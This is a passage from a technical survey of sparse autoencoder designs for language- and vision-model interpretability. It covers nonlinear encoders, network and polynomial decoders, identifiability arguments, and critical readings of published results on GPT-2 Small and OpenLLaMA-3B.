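1. Set every latent to zero and start with the residual r = x − b.
2. Compute the dot product of r with every decoder direction and select the largest.
3. Add that dot product to the selected latent, and subtract the same amount of its direction from r.
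4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, or until the residual is small.

After each step, the residual is orthogonal to the direction just selected, because d·(r − (d·r)d) = 0 when d has length 1. The next direction selected therefore captures something the last one left out. Each step is linear in the residual, but the residual depends on which latents the earlier steps selected, so the code is a nonlinear function of x even though the reconstruction is a sum of fixed directions.

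For x = d₁ + d₂, matching pursuit gives latent 1 a value of 0.5, then latent 2 a value of 0.75, and then keeps updating the two in turn as both values approach 1. Orthogonal matching pursuit, the variant that Mendoza-Smith uses, recalculates the values of all selected latents after each selection, so it reaches the exact code in two steps.

An encoder can also use more than the activation it encodes. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues built such an encoder for vision models in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026). Vision models split an image into small square patches with one activation each, and this encoder estimates part of each patch's code from the neighbouring patches. On synthetic data, it recovered the true concepts better than a standard SAE in 288 of 300 settings. On activations from DINOv2, a vision model, its latents covered whole objects and regions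 more consistently, but its reconstruction error was larger in fine detail. A later section covers quadratic encoders, which multiply entries of x together, along with other polynomial designs.

### Results on synthetic data

O'Neill and colleagues compared the first three replacements with a standard SAE on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They paired each true feature with a latent and averaged the correlations between them, so a score of 1 means perfect recovery. They then varied how much of the problem the methods had to solve:

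- With the true codes as training targets, the best hidden-layer encoder scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.
- With the true dictionary supplied, hidden-layer encoders scored nearly 10 per cent higher than the SAE, and inference-time optimisation scored highest.
- With neither supplied, as in real use, the hidden-layer encoder was only slightly better than the SAE at recovering the codes, and inference-time optimisation gave a similar score. Full sparse coding scored over 10 per cent higher than all of them.

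In the last case, hidden-layer encoders and sparse coding both recovered the dictionary about 10 per cent better than the SAE. A weak encoder therefore also affects the directions the decoder learns during training, and a better search afterwards can't correct them. When the researchers varied the number of features and dimensions, sparse coding outperformed the SAE in almost every setting, while the hidden-layer encoder and the SAE performed roughly equally.

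In the main synthetic test of MP-SAE, Costa and colleagues arranged 20 features in a tree, in which some parent features had three children and a child could be active only when its parent was. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs (the latter apply the TopK limit across a batch of inputs) learned child latents that pointed partly along the parent's direction. This is called feature absorption, and it lets one latent represent both features. Matryoshka SAEs sometimes avoided it but distorted the relations between siblings. MP-SAE recovered the whole dictionary when the correlation between features on the same level was 0 or 0.3. At 0.6 it recovered only part of the structure, and at 0.9 it kept the hierarchy but lost the similarity between siblings.

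The theorem doesn't apply here because it requires more features than dimensions, and these 20 features occupy 20 dimensions. If the features are linearly independent, a single matrix can recover all their sizes exactly. The standard SAEs failed here because training favoured using fewer active latents. MP-SAE's success is evidence that its encoder leads training towards a better dictionary, but it is weak evidence about the size of the amortisation gap.

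On activations from four vision models, MP-SAE also explained more variance than standard SAEs at similar sparsity. Running MP-SAE for more steps after training never increases its reconstruction error, whereas a TopK SAE may get worse if k differs from its training value. Costa and colleagues report only preliminary results for language models. They also warn that a greedy search can make poor early choices, and that their design may work less well on data without a hierarchy.

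### The comparison on GPT-2

The best-known evidence for nonlinear encoders in a language model comes from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the residual stream, each with 16,896 latents, using 406 million tokens of web text. The first was a ReLU SAE, the second had an encoder with one hidden layer of 8,448 units, and the third used sparse coding with 100 search steps per batch.

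| | One-layer SAE | Hidden-layer encoder | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised error | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Active latents per input | 35.7 | 31.1 | about 18.6 |
| Dead latents | 11% | 22% | none |
| Median interpretability score | about 0.6 | 0.83 | about 0.6 |

The hidden-layer encoder had 10 per cent lower error than the SAE and used 13 per cent fewer active latents. It also had twice as many dead latents, which never activate, or about 1,900 more. It has about 149 million weights, against 13 million for the SAE's encoder, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of a hidden layer from that of a larger encoder. The sparse coding figures are hard to compare with the others because the codes were never exactly zero, so the count of active latents depends on a cut-off chosen afterwards.

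The interpretability result was the most surprising, since a more powerful encoder might be expected to produce latents that are harder to interpret. The researchers automatically tested the interpretability of 500 randomly chosen latents per dictionary. GPT-4o described each latent from the ten tokens that activated it most strongly and the output words that its decoder direction promotes. A second copy of GPT-4o then used the description to pick out examples that activate the latent. The score is F1, which combines the share of selected examples that activated the latent with the share of activating examples that were selected.

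This is weaker evidence than the gap between 0.83 and 0.6 suggests. With equal numbers of activating and non-activating examples, a scorer that accepted every example would get an F1 of 0.67. The SAE's median was below that, so its latents may have scored poorly for reasons unrelated to their meaning. O'Neill and colleagues also report a Kruskal–Wallis statistic of 1,856, which appears to be an error because the statistic can't exceed 1,499 for 1,500 scores. Even a correct significance test would compare latents from only one training run of each design, and another run might differ.

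O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They used a ReLU SAE with the older sparsity penalty, and suggest repeating the work with TopK and JumpReLU designs. They tested descriptions only on strong activations, where latents tend to look most specific. They had not optimised their sparse coding for data of this size, and they could not explain why the hidden-layer encoder was more interpretable. The comparison also covers only one layer of one small model.

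### Whether the encoder or the dictionary is the bottleneck

Later work has tested the gap on other models and data but has not repeated the interpretability comparison. Mendoza-Smith trained SAEs whose decoder directions each have only a few nonzero entries, which saves memory, and compared them with ordinary SAEs on four language models. Orthogonal matching pursuit improved the reconstructions more than the other search methods tested. When the two kinds of decoder had the same number of learned values, part of the difference in quality came from the encoder.

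Barin-Pacela, Klindt and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about replacing only the encoder. They tested whether SAEs work on new combinations of familiar features. In their simplest case, features 1 and 2 occur together in training, as do 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 never do. An encoder can then treat signs of feature 2 as evidence for feature 1, which fails when 1 and 3 occur together. A separate search for each input doesn't depend on which pairs were common in training.

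With the true dictionary, FISTA handled new combinations almost perfectly, and a classifier trained on its codes was about 97 per cent accurate with 50 to 10,000 features. With a trained SAE's dictionary, FISTA recovered the features hardly better than the SAE's own encoder. Starting the search from the encoder's code didn't help. The SAE's decoder directions were too far from the true ones for any search to recover the right code. The comparison included MP-SAE, ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK designs.

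This agrees with the small gain that Engels and colleagues got from a search with fixed SAE decoders, and with the synthetic experiments of O'Neill and colleagues, in which a better encoder during training produced a better dictionary. To help, stronger inference probably has to be part of training.

Even using FISTA throughout training may not be enough for large dictionaries. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues did this with 100 features, the recovery score rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once there were 1,000 examples. More data didn't close the gap for SAEs. But with 10,000 features, the score for FISTA training fell to about 0.3, so it too failed to find the right directions. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, text classification was 95.8 per cent accurate using FISTA's codes, only slightly better than the 95.6 per cent using raw activations. A TopK SAE reached 94.6 per cent and did worse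 than FISTA on all eight datasets. None of these datasets withheld combinations of concepts, so we can't tell from them whether the benefit for new combinations carries over to language models.

### What happens to a latent's input direction

All of these designs keep the linear decoder and its three properties, which O'Neill and colleagues consider an advantage for uses such as steering. However, the latents in these designs no longer have fixed input directions.

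In a one-layer encoder, row wᵢ is the latent's input direction. The residual stream is a sum of earlier outputs, so the value before the threshold splits as

wᵢ·x + cᵢ = wᵢ·h₀ + Σₖ (wᵢ·Attnₖ + wᵢ·MLPₖ) + cᵢ,

with one term for each earlier block. If an earlier dictionary has a latent that writes the direction d′ⱼ into the stream, the virtual weight wᵢ·d′ⱼ measures how strongly that latent drives this one. Apart from the model's normalisation, it is the same for every input.

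A better encoder has no single row like this for each latent. In the three-direction example, the correct value of latent 1 is ⅔(d₁ − d₃)·x when latent 2 is also active, and ⅔(d₁ − d₂)·x when latent 3 is. The latent writes in one direction but reads from two, 60 degrees apart. In a large dictionary, a latent could have a different input direction for every set of latents active with it. For example, if matching pursuit selects latent i first and latent j second, latent j reads the direction dⱼ − (dᵢ·dⱼ)dᵢ, which depends on i. A ReLU encoder with hidden layers is similar because it is linear within each of many regions, and each latent's input direction changes at the borders between them.

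A researcher can still find the direction a latent reads on a particular input and use it to divide the latent's value among earlier blocks, but the shares no longer predict the effect of removing a block's contribution. Suppose three blocks write d₁, d₂ and 0.5d₃ into the plane. Since the three directions sum to zero, the total is 0.5d₁ + 0.5d₂, and the correct code is (0.5, 0.5, 0). For this input, latent 1 reads the direction ⅔(d₁ − d₃), which gives the blocks shares of 1, 0 and −0.5. Although the second block's share is 0, removing it changes the activation to d₁ + 0.5d₃, whose code is (1, 0, 0.5), so latent 1 doubles. With a one-layer encoder, a block's share always equals the change in the latent's pre-threshold value when the block is removed.

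This is even harder when the encoder reads several activations. In Mencattini and colleagues' design, a latent's value at one patch can come from neighbouring patches, so a researcher also has to trace the history of each of those patches.

### Whether a stronger encoder finds too much

Bricken and colleagues tried several classical dictionary learning methods before choosing a simple encoder. They chose it because they wanted to train on billions of activations and were concerned that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the model itself can't access. Exact compressed sensing is NP-hard, and a neural network certainly doesn't solve it in a few layers. A one-layer encoder closely resembles the MLP layers inside a language model, so it should be about as good as they are at extracting features from superposition.

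O'Neill and colleagues reply that this is too restrictive, because activations come from many rounds of attention and MLP processing. They argue that an encoder should match the complexity of the representations it encodes, and cite the high interpretability of their hidden-layer latents as support. They even claim that their findings refute the need for simple encoders.

The first part of this reply doesn't fully answer the objection, which concerns what the remaining layers can extract from an activation, however many layers produced it. A single MLP neuron applies a nonlinear function to one weighted sum, much as a latent in a one-layer encoder does. In the three-direction example, no ReLU neuron in the next layer could compute the first latent correctly for every input. Two MLP layers in a row could, since the perfect encoder needs one hidden layer and one output layer. At layer 9 of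 GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, a few layers remain, so the model might still be able to extract a feature that requires one hidden layer. However, the encoder's hidden layer is nearly three times as wide as the model's MLP layers. The objection applies much more strongly to a search with 100 steps, although the model may not need an exact code to use a feature.

Interpretability scores also don't show whether the model uses what a latent represents. They measure how well a description predicts when the latent is active, and a strong encoder could compute an easily described property from information that the model never uses. The linear decoder partly guards against this, because a latent lowers the reconstruction error only if activations tend to contain its direction when it is active. But later layers might ignore that direction. A strong encoder can also assign one latent to a common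 combination of two features, with a direction that is the sum of theirs. This lowers the number of active latents, and the combination may be easy to describe even if the model treats the two features separately.

The measurements on GPT-2 (error, sparsity, dead latents and descriptions) cannot detect these cases. Detecting them requires testing whether the model uses a feature, which a later section covers. Until a hidden-layer encoder passes such tests, there is better evidence that it lowers error than that it helps explain the model. A one-layer encoder needs the same tests, but its latents at least do no more computation than a single layer of the model could.

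## Decoders built from small networks

The encoders in the previous section all leave the reconstruction as a sum of fixed directions. Replacing the decoder matrix with a small neural network removes that restriction. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) describes a decoder as a hypothesis about how a model builds its activations from concepts. A linear decoder is a strong hypothesis, that concepts add up along fixed directions. Using a small network instead weakens the hypothesis by an amount that depends on where the network is placed.

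### Three designs

A joint network passes the whole code through one network. With a single hidden layer, it is

x̂ = g(z) = W₂·ReLU(W₁z + c₁) + c₂.

Training follows the same steps as for a standard SAE, except that a network decoder has no columns to hold at length 1. The model could therefore shrink every latent and enlarge the decoder's weights to compensate. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty on those weights to prevent this. A TopK rule also avoids the problem.

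The latents lose all three properties they have under a linear decoder. Suppose a hidden unit computes ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1). Raising z₁ from 0 to 1 leaves the unit at 0 when z₂ is 0, but raises it from 0 to 1 when z₂ is 1. The reconstruction is still a weighted sum of fixed directions, the columns of W₂, but the weights are now the hidden units' activations, and nothing makes those sparse or easy to interpret.

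An additive decoder gives each latent its own small network:

x̂ = b + g₁(z₁) + g₂(z₂) + … + gₘ(zₘ)

All the small networks train together on the same squared error. The reconstruction is still an exact sum of one term per latent, but the latents no longer have fixed directions. After a later linear map M, the term for latent i is M·gᵢ(zᵢ). A researcher can still compute a latent's effect on every output score in advance, but the effect on each score is a curve in zᵢ rather than the single number a linear decoder gives.

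In this design, a latent with eight hidden units of its own needs 6,160 decoder weights for activations with 768 entries, compared with 768 for a fixed direction. The latent's value also represents a position on a curve, whereas in a standard SAE it represents the strength of a feature. A penalty on the value's size would therefore pull every position towards zero, and a TopK rule would drop the latent more often at one end of the curve than at the other, so the encoder needs a separate signal for whether the latent is on. If the feature also varies in strength, the strength r and position θ have to enter the same small network, because r·(cos θ, sin θ) cannot be written as a function of r plus a function of θ.

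The remaining design keeps the matrix and adds a small network for whatever the matrix misses:

x̂ = Dz + b + r(z)

Designers can train an SAE, freeze it, and then train the small network r to predict the error x − Dz − b from the code z. Or they can train all the parts at once on the total error.

The six-dimensional curve from the section on curved features shows what this can gain. Apart from a constant factor, two latents z₁ = cos θ and z₂ = sin θ supply the first two entries through the matrix. The remainder network can compute the other four from them:

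cos 2θ = z₁² − z₂², sin 2θ = 2z₁z₂, cos 3θ = 4z₁³ − 3z₁, sin 3θ = 3z₂ − 4z₂³

The code needs two active latents, whereas an exact linear decoder needs six. If latents can't be negative, the dictionary needs four latents, with at most two active. The encoder needs only one matrix. *Model reduction of parametric ordinary differential equations via autoencoders* (2025) gives the general condition that a linear encoder and a nonlinear decoder can reproduce a curve exactly if some linear projection keeps all its points distinct. A single latent with a one-layer encoder would fail here because any weighted sum of the entries returns to its starting value as θ goes once round, so it takes the same value at two different positions.

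The matrix part Dz keeps all three properties, and r(z) may have none of them. Under joint training even the decoder directions are ambiguous, because for any matrix A

Dz + r(z) = (D + A)z + (r(z) − Az).

Unless the designer prevents r from containing a linear part, training can move any amount of a latent's direction from D into r without changing the reconstruction.

### A joint network on GPT-2 Small

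Apart from polynomial decoders, which the next section covers, the only published examples trained on real activations seem to be one joint network and one linear decoder with a remainder. Lu and colleagues use network decoders on artificial data and images, but switch to a linear decoder for language-model activations. Nobody seems to have published an additive decoder trained on language-model activations.

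The joint network comes from *Deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too* (Abraham, 2025), a forum post on SAEs with hidden layers on both sides of the sparse code. Abraham trained these SAEs with a TopK rule on the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. With 12,288 latents and one hidden layer on each side, the deep SAE had lower error than a standard SAE with the same number of active latents.

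Abraham then compared the interpretability of three SAEs, each with 24,576 latents, 128 of them active. One was standard, one had a hidden layer of 1,536 units in each of the encoder and decoder, and one had two hidden layers in each. Two automated tests scored how well one could predict which passages would activate a latent and which words within those passages would do so. The deep SAEs scored at least as well as the standard one on both tests, and slightly better on passages.

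This result reveals little about the decoder. The tests measure only when a latent activates, which the encoder determines, so the scores would be the same whatever the decoder did with the latent. Deeper SAEs also had more dead latents, which is why Abraham doesn't claim that either design is more interpretable. The lower error doesn't show what the decoder contributed either, since the encoder also gained hidden layers, and O'Neill and colleagues got a lower error on the same model from a hidden-layer encoder alone. Abraham tried a version with hidden layers only in the encoder and thought it more likely to produce latents with a single meaning, but set it aside because its dead latents responded differently to changes in the design.

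Abraham argues that if SAEs worked only because models store features as directions, extra dense layers should mix those features together, and interpretable latents would be surprising. But Abraham also notes that the hidden layers might group linear features that often occur together and separate them again in the decoder. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

### A linear decoder with interaction terms

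Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, trained a linear decoder with a remainder on activations from OpenLLaMA-3B, an open language model. Claflin hypothesizes that an activation stores both which features are present and how they combine. For example, "surprise" with "birthday" produces joy, while "surprise" with "diagnosis" produces anxiety.

 The SAE has 50,000 latents, of which 1,024 are active, and reads activations with 3,200 entries from layer 16. The reconstruction has three parts:

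x̂ = (Dz + b) + (Wz + c) + r(z)

W is a second matrix of the same shape as D. To compute r, the design gives each latent a learned vector vᵢ of 300 numbers and forms

p = ½[(Σ zᵢvᵢ)² − Σ (zᵢvᵢ)²] = Σ zᵢzⱼ(vᵢ ⊙ vⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j,

where the squares and the product ⊙ apply entry by entry. A small network then turns p into a vector the size of the activation. The formula gives each of the 1.25 billion pairs of latents an interaction term while learning only 15 million numbers. The small network on top mixes these pairs into higher-order combinations, which Claflin acknowledges the design can't separate.

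Claflin first trained the parts in sequence. Adding W and r to a finished SAE lowered the validation error from 0.367 to 0.281, and the linear part made up 95.5 per cent of the correction. The baseline kept only the 250 largest latents per input, but the description suggests that the SAE learned its decoder with 1,024 active latents. If so, refitting a matrix to the shorter code should help, and this may account for much of the gain.

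Joint training on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text gave an error of 0.162, 41 per cent lower than the SAE's 0.275. Claflin also put the reconstructions into the model and measured the KL divergence between its new and original predicted probabilities, and the rise in its prediction loss.

| Added component | Improvement in KL divergence | Improvement in cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (Wz + c) | 50.9% | 25.7% |
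| Nonlinear r(z) | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Both | 51.9% | 26.2% |

Claflin credits the nonlinear component with 16.5 per cent of the total improvement (8.6 divided by 51.9). But most of that overlaps with the linear component's contribution, so adding the nonlinear component to the linear one gains only one percentage point.

The gain from the linear component is puzzling, because Dz + Wz = (D + W)z. If both matrices receive the same sparse code, as the formulas indicate, a single matrix could replace them. W holds about 160 million of the design's 496 million weights but doesn't let the decoder represent anything new. Its benefit would have to come from training, for instance because two summed matrices learn faster than one. The paper also reports a 50,000-latent SAE with an error of 0.136. If that figure is on the same scale as the others, a standard linear SAE did better than the joint model.

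The same algebra undermines a second finding. After joint training, the columns of D fell into two groups, with squared lengths around 0.05 and 0.37. Claflin interprets the short columns as features that specialise in combining with others, but training can move a latent's direction from D to W without affecting the reconstruction, so a short column in D need not mean a different role. Claflin's correlation of −0.987 between a column's squared length and the share of the latent's weight in the added components partly follows from the definition of that share, since a shorter column leaves a larger share for everything else.

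An intervention gives the most direct evidence for real interactions. Claflin trained another SAE, with 7,500 latents, on the internal activations of the nonlinear component, which holds about 3 per cent of the weights, and looked for latents that responded to combinations of formal or casual and emotional or neutral text. Fixing the most sensitive latent at different values changed the scores of formal and casual words by amounts that depended on how emotional the words were (p = 0.027). This evidence is modest because the latent was picked out of thousands. The text that activated these latents most strongly was mostly words like "that" and closing brackets, so Claflin could not say what the latents meant.

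### A fair comparison of reconstruction error

Any decoder sees only the code, and this limits what it can gain. For a fixed encoder, the best possible reconstruction is E[x | z], the average activation over all inputs with the code z. The most a nonlinear decoder can remove from a linear decoder's mean squared error is therefore

E‖E[x | z] − (Dz + b)‖²,

which is zero if that average is already linear in the code. Researchers can estimate this gain by freezing the encoder, refitting D by least squares, training a network on the same codes and comparing the two on new text. Refitting matters because a network would otherwise get credit for correcting shrinkage, which a matrix could do as well.

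When the encoder trains along with the decoder, a fair comparison also needs the same L0. TopK makes this easier because it fixes the number of active latents, as *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes, whereas a sparsity penalty controls that number only indirectly. Even at the same L0, a flexible decoder may extract far more information from each latent's exact value than a linear one. Rounding every value to the same number of bits in both designs would limit this.

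The linear baseline should also have as many weights as the nonlinear model. Abraham's SAE with one hidden layer on each side has about 78 million weights, while the standard SAE has 38 million. A standard SAE with the same number of weights as Abraham's would have 50,688 latents instead of 24,576. For Claflin's design, the matched baseline would have about 77,500 latents instead of 50,000. Neither Abraham nor Claflin reports a matched baseline, although Abraham suggests controlling for the number of weights.

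Ideally, researchers would train linear dictionaries at several widths beyond that. Michaud and colleagues showed that linear SAEs can lower their loss by covering a curve with more latents, and Claflin accepts that much larger SAEs might learn some of what the added components capture. Plotting error against width would show how many extra linear latents would match the nonlinear decoder. Claflin trained a second SAE on the first one's errors and found no significant improvement, but that is a different test from training one wider dictionary from the start. Engels and colleagues likewise found that SAEs trained on the nonlinear part of the error performed worse.

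The six-dimensional curve shows why the number of weights matters. A decoder with one latent and 24 ReLU hidden units can trace the curve with 24 straight segments. If the corners lie on the curve, the error is about 0.001, and the decoder has 198 weights. A linear dictionary with 24 directions and two active latents has a slightly lower error with 150 decoder weights. The network uses one latent instead of 24, but it still divides the curve into 24 pieces, one for each hidden unit.

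### Why sparsity constrains a flexible decoder less

With 100 latents and exactly two active, there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 possible active pairs. Suppose for simplicity that every active latent has the value 1. A linear decoder has only 100 vectors with which to produce all 4,950 reconstructions, so the reconstructions have to fit together. For example, replacing latent 3 with latent 2 always has the same effect, whichever latent is active alongside:

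x̂₁₂ − x̂₁₃ = d₂ − d₃ = x̂₄₂ − x̂₄₃

The same rule holds for an additive decoder, with g₂(1) − g₃(1) on the right-hand side. An unconstrained decoder can instead assign each pair its own vector. For activations with 768 entries, that means 3.8 million freely chosen numbers, compared with 76,800 for the linear decoder.

Some of this freedom may be useful. *PolySAE* (2026) proposes a polynomial decoder and gives the example of "coffee" and "star", which together may need a direction for "Starbucks" that neither has alone. A linear dictionary would need an extra latent for that direction.

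But pairs that share a latent need not represent related things. Suppose the activations form 4,950 clusters, which is the number of possible pairs of 100 latents. The encoder could arbitrarily assign each cluster its own pair, and the decoder could use the pair to look up the cluster's centre. The code would have an L0 of 2 and a low error, but each latent would appear in 99 unrelated clusters and mean almost nothing on its own. The code would be an index with no interpretable parts, as in the infinitely wide SAE that Karvonen and colleagues imagined.

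Real decoders are more limited than this. Abraham's SAEs with 24,576 latents have 302 million possible pairs, but the decoder with one hidden layer has only 39 million weights, too few to store a separate vector for each pair. A one-layer encoder also can't number clusters arbitrarily, because each latent before the threshold is a weighted sum of the activation's entries. The risk grows with the size of both networks and is greatest when the encoder and decoder each have several hidden layers.

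When the decoder is flexible, the number of active latents can depend heavily on the training method, even if reconstruction is nearly perfect. Lu and colleagues generated data from four curved surfaces with 5, 5, 10 and 10 dimensions, inside a 100-dimensional space, and gave every design a decoder with several layers. All of them reached a reconstruction error of about 0.001 or less. The SAE with the usual sparsity penalty used 20 to 39 latents per surface, and the TopK SAE used 10 to 19. Lu and colleagues' own design, VAEase, learns a noise level for each latent on each input and shuts off latents that have become pure noise. It used 5, 5, 11 and 11 latents, close to the true dimensions.

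### Whether the data determine the latents

A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the training objective determine its latents, up to harmless changes such as their order and scale. If it isn't identifiable, two researchers could train equally good dictionaries on the same model and describe different features, with no way to choose between them.

For a known linear decoder D, sparsity can make the code unique. Suppose two codes z and z′, each with at most k active latents, give the same reconstruction. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. If every set of 2k decoder directions is linearly independent, z and z′ must be equal. Mathematicians have also proved that enough examples of enough combinations of active latents determine the dictionary, up to order and scale.

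Most of these proofs assume that the data are sparse sums of fixed directions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) drops that assumption and derives properties that any optimal linear dictionary must have. One is that no latent turns on only while another is active. An optimal dictionary therefore can't have both a latent for base64 text and one for digits within base64 text, even if the model represents both, and has to split the broad category instead. As dictionaries grow, they keep refining such categories until each ray of data has its own latent. Even when a unique linear dictionary optimizes the objective, the model's own features may differ from it.

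With a general decoder, the code is not unique. For any invertible function h, replacing the code z with h(z) and the decoder g with one that first undoes h gives the same reconstruction. Sparsity rules out some choices of h but leaves many. In the example with 100 latents, any reshuffling of the 4,950 pairs keeps two latents active, and a general decoder can undo it, so there are about 10^16,141 equivalent codes. With a linear decoder, reordering the latents gives about 10^158 codes, which differ only in how the latents are numbered.

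Requiring the latents to be statistically independent doesn't help. Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers independent quantities from mixtures of them. If the mixture is linear and at most one of the quantities has a Gaussian distribution, independence determines them up to order and scale. For nonlinear mixtures, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that it does not. A simple construction shows why. Stretch each of two independent quantities so that it has a standard Gaussian distribution, giving u₁ and u₂, and then rotate them by 45 degrees:

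u₁′ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2, u₂′ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2

The new quantities are also independent, because rotating two independent standard Gaussians leaves their joint distribution unchanged. But each one mixes both originals, so if u₁ was temperature and u₂ was formality, neither new latent represents temperature or formality alone. A general decoder reconstructs the data equally well from either pair.

A researcher also can't settle the matter by checking that a linear probe can read a latent from the activation. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) gave random, untrained networks two known quantities as input. When the networks had about 100 hidden units, a linear probe could recover both quantities almost perfectly. They propose also testing the reverse, by measuring how much of the activation's variance a linear function of the latents can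 explain. Random networks scored only about 0.2, while suitably trained ones scored close to 1. But a genuine curved feature also scores low, as Kutluozen and colleagues point out, so the test can't distinguish it from an arbitrary relabelling.

### Restrictions that restore uniqueness

Additive decoders escape the problem if their curves bend enough. Suppose two additive decoders with two latents each produce the same activations:

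g₁(z₁) + g₂(z₂) = ĝ₁(ẑ₁) + ĝ₂(ẑ₂)

Suppose also that each old latent zᵢ is a smooth function of the new latents ẑ₁ and ẑ₂. The right-hand side has no interaction term, so differentiating it once by ẑ₁ and once by ẑ₂ gives zero. The same must hold on the left, where the chain rule gives

Σᵢ [gᵢ″·(∂zᵢ/∂ẑ₁)(∂zᵢ/∂ẑ₂) + gᵢ′·(∂²zᵢ/∂ẑ₁∂ẑ₂)] = 0.

If the four vectors g₁′, g₁″, g₂′ and g₂″ are linearly independent, every coefficient in this sum must be zero. In particular, (∂zᵢ/∂ẑ₁)(∂zᵢ/∂ẑ₂) = 0, so around any point each old latent depends on only one new latent. The relabelling can swap the latents or stretch their scales, but it can't mix them.

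For two circles in perpendicular planes, the four vectors are independent and the two angles are identifiable. For straight lines, gᵢ″ is zero and the argument fails, so linear dictionaries have to rely on sparsity. The curvature that makes a feature hard for a linear dictionary to represent also makes it identifiable in an additive dictionary.

Sébastien Lachapelle and colleagues proved a general version of this result in 2023, in which each term may depend on a group of latents. Their theorem separates the groups but doesn't identify the coordinates within each group. For example, it would separate a circular day-of-the-week feature that varies in strength from a feature for years, but it wouldn't establish that one of the day latents is the angle and the other the strength. Additive decoders can also reconstruct combinations of values that never occurred in training, because the vector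 each curve contributes doesn't depend on the other curves. The encoder would still have to find the right code for those combinations, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues saw trained SAEs fail at this.

It is unclear whether language-model activations satisfy the conditions. Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points on separate curved shapes, which is the structure an additive decoder with groups assumes. This is an assumption, and cases like "Starbucks" would violate it if the pair really has its own direction. The argument above also needs two independent vectors per latent, so activations with 768 entries could support at most 384 latents, while sparse dictionaries have tens of thousands. If 30 latents are active at a time, each active set needs only 60 independent vectors, but a full proof would have to connect the different sets, probably by combining this argument with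 the uniqueness results for sparse codes.

*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts almost no restriction on the shape of g. It relies on the pattern of which latents affect which entries of the data. Suppose latent A affects entries 1 and 2, latent B affects only entry 1, and latent C affects only entry 2. Under the paper's conditions, any equally good model with no more of these connections than the true one must keep A separate from B and C, and B and C separate from each other. If every latent has a sufficiently distinctive pattern, each one is identifiable up to a stretching of its own scale. The pattern doesn't have to be sparse, and a single differing connection can be enough. Training penalises the number of connections instead of the number of active latents.

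Zheng and colleagues tested this on artificial data and on images with known factors such as colour and shape. On the Shapes3D image set, one measure of how well the latents separated the factors rose from 0.48 to 0.58 with the penalty on connections, but stayed at 0.48 with a penalty on the latents themselves. The gains were less consistent on other image sets and models, and two scores for a diffusion-based model fell slightly. None of the tests used language-model activations.

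Sparse dictionaries for language models break several of the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires different codes to give different data. A smooth decoder with more latents than the activation has entries can meet this condition only if the codes are restricted to sparse ones, but the theorem rules out that restriction by requiring every combination of latent values to have positive probability. The residual stream adds another difficulty because its individual entries have no special role. Every layer reads and writes through matrices, so a typical feature affects nearly all the entries. If every latent affects every entry, the patterns are all the same and cannot be used to distinguish the latents.

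## Polynomial decoders and bilinear autoencoders

A general network can hide almost any function of the code in its weights. A low-degree polynomial can't, because it amounts to a list of coefficients. For example, if a decoder goes no further than products of two latents, it has the form

x̂ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ + Σ zᵢzⱼqᵢⱼ,

and zᵢzⱼqᵢⱼ is exactly what latents i and j add jointly when both are active. A researcher can compute the vector qᵢⱼ from the weights without running the model on any text.

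Two designs rely on this. PolySAE multiplies latents together in the decoder. Bilinear autoencoders multiply the activation's entries together in the encoder and reconstruct those products instead of the activation.

### Products of latents in PolySAE

The design in *PolySAE* keeps the standard one-layer encoder with a TopK, BatchTopK or Matryoshka rule. Its decoder first forms weighted sums of the latents and then adds squares and cubes of some of them:

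p = Uᵀz

x̂ = b + C₁p + λ₂C₂(p₁², …, p_R²) + λ₃C₃(p₁³, …, p_R³)

The vector p has as many entries as the activation, but only the first R are squared and cubed. R is 64 for GPT-2 Small and 128 for the three larger models in the experiments. Both λ₂ and λ₃ are learned, and setting them to zero gives a standard SAE. The columns of U are orthonormal, and the training procedure restores this after every step.

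The interactions come from squaring a sum. Suppose one entry of p is 0.5 times a "star" latent plus 0.4 times a "coffee" latent, and both latents equal 2. The entry is then 1.8, and its square is 3.24. If only "star" were active, the square would be 1, and if only "coffee" were active, it would be 0.64. The remaining 1.6 appears only when both are active, and it moves the reconstruction along one column of C₂.

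On GPT-2 Small with 16,384 latents, the design adds about 688,000 weights to a standard SAE's 25.2 million, or roughly 3 per cent. About 590,000 of these come from writing the linear part as C₁Uᵀ, which can represent exactly the same matrices D as before and does not model interactions. The other 98,000 are for the squares and cubes, which do.

The decoder has few weights for interactions, so its nonlinear part has a short description. Each of the 64 entries of p contributes its square times one fixed vector and its cube times another. The nonlinear part is therefore a sum of 64 curves, and a researcher could plot all of them. However, each entry of p is a weighted sum over all 16,384 latents, and nothing in the design makes those weights sparse. The published analysis covers pairs and triples of latents rather than these curves.

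In all four models C₁ is square, and a learned square matrix almost always has an inverse. If y = C₁p is the linear part of the reconstruction, then p = C₁⁻¹y, so the squares and cubes depend on the code only through y. PolySAE therefore adds up fixed directions, as a standard SAE does, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Two codes with the same sum always get the same reconstruction. The interaction vector of two latents also follows from their directions, so unlike the look-up table in the previous section, the decoder can't assign an arbitrary vector to each pair.

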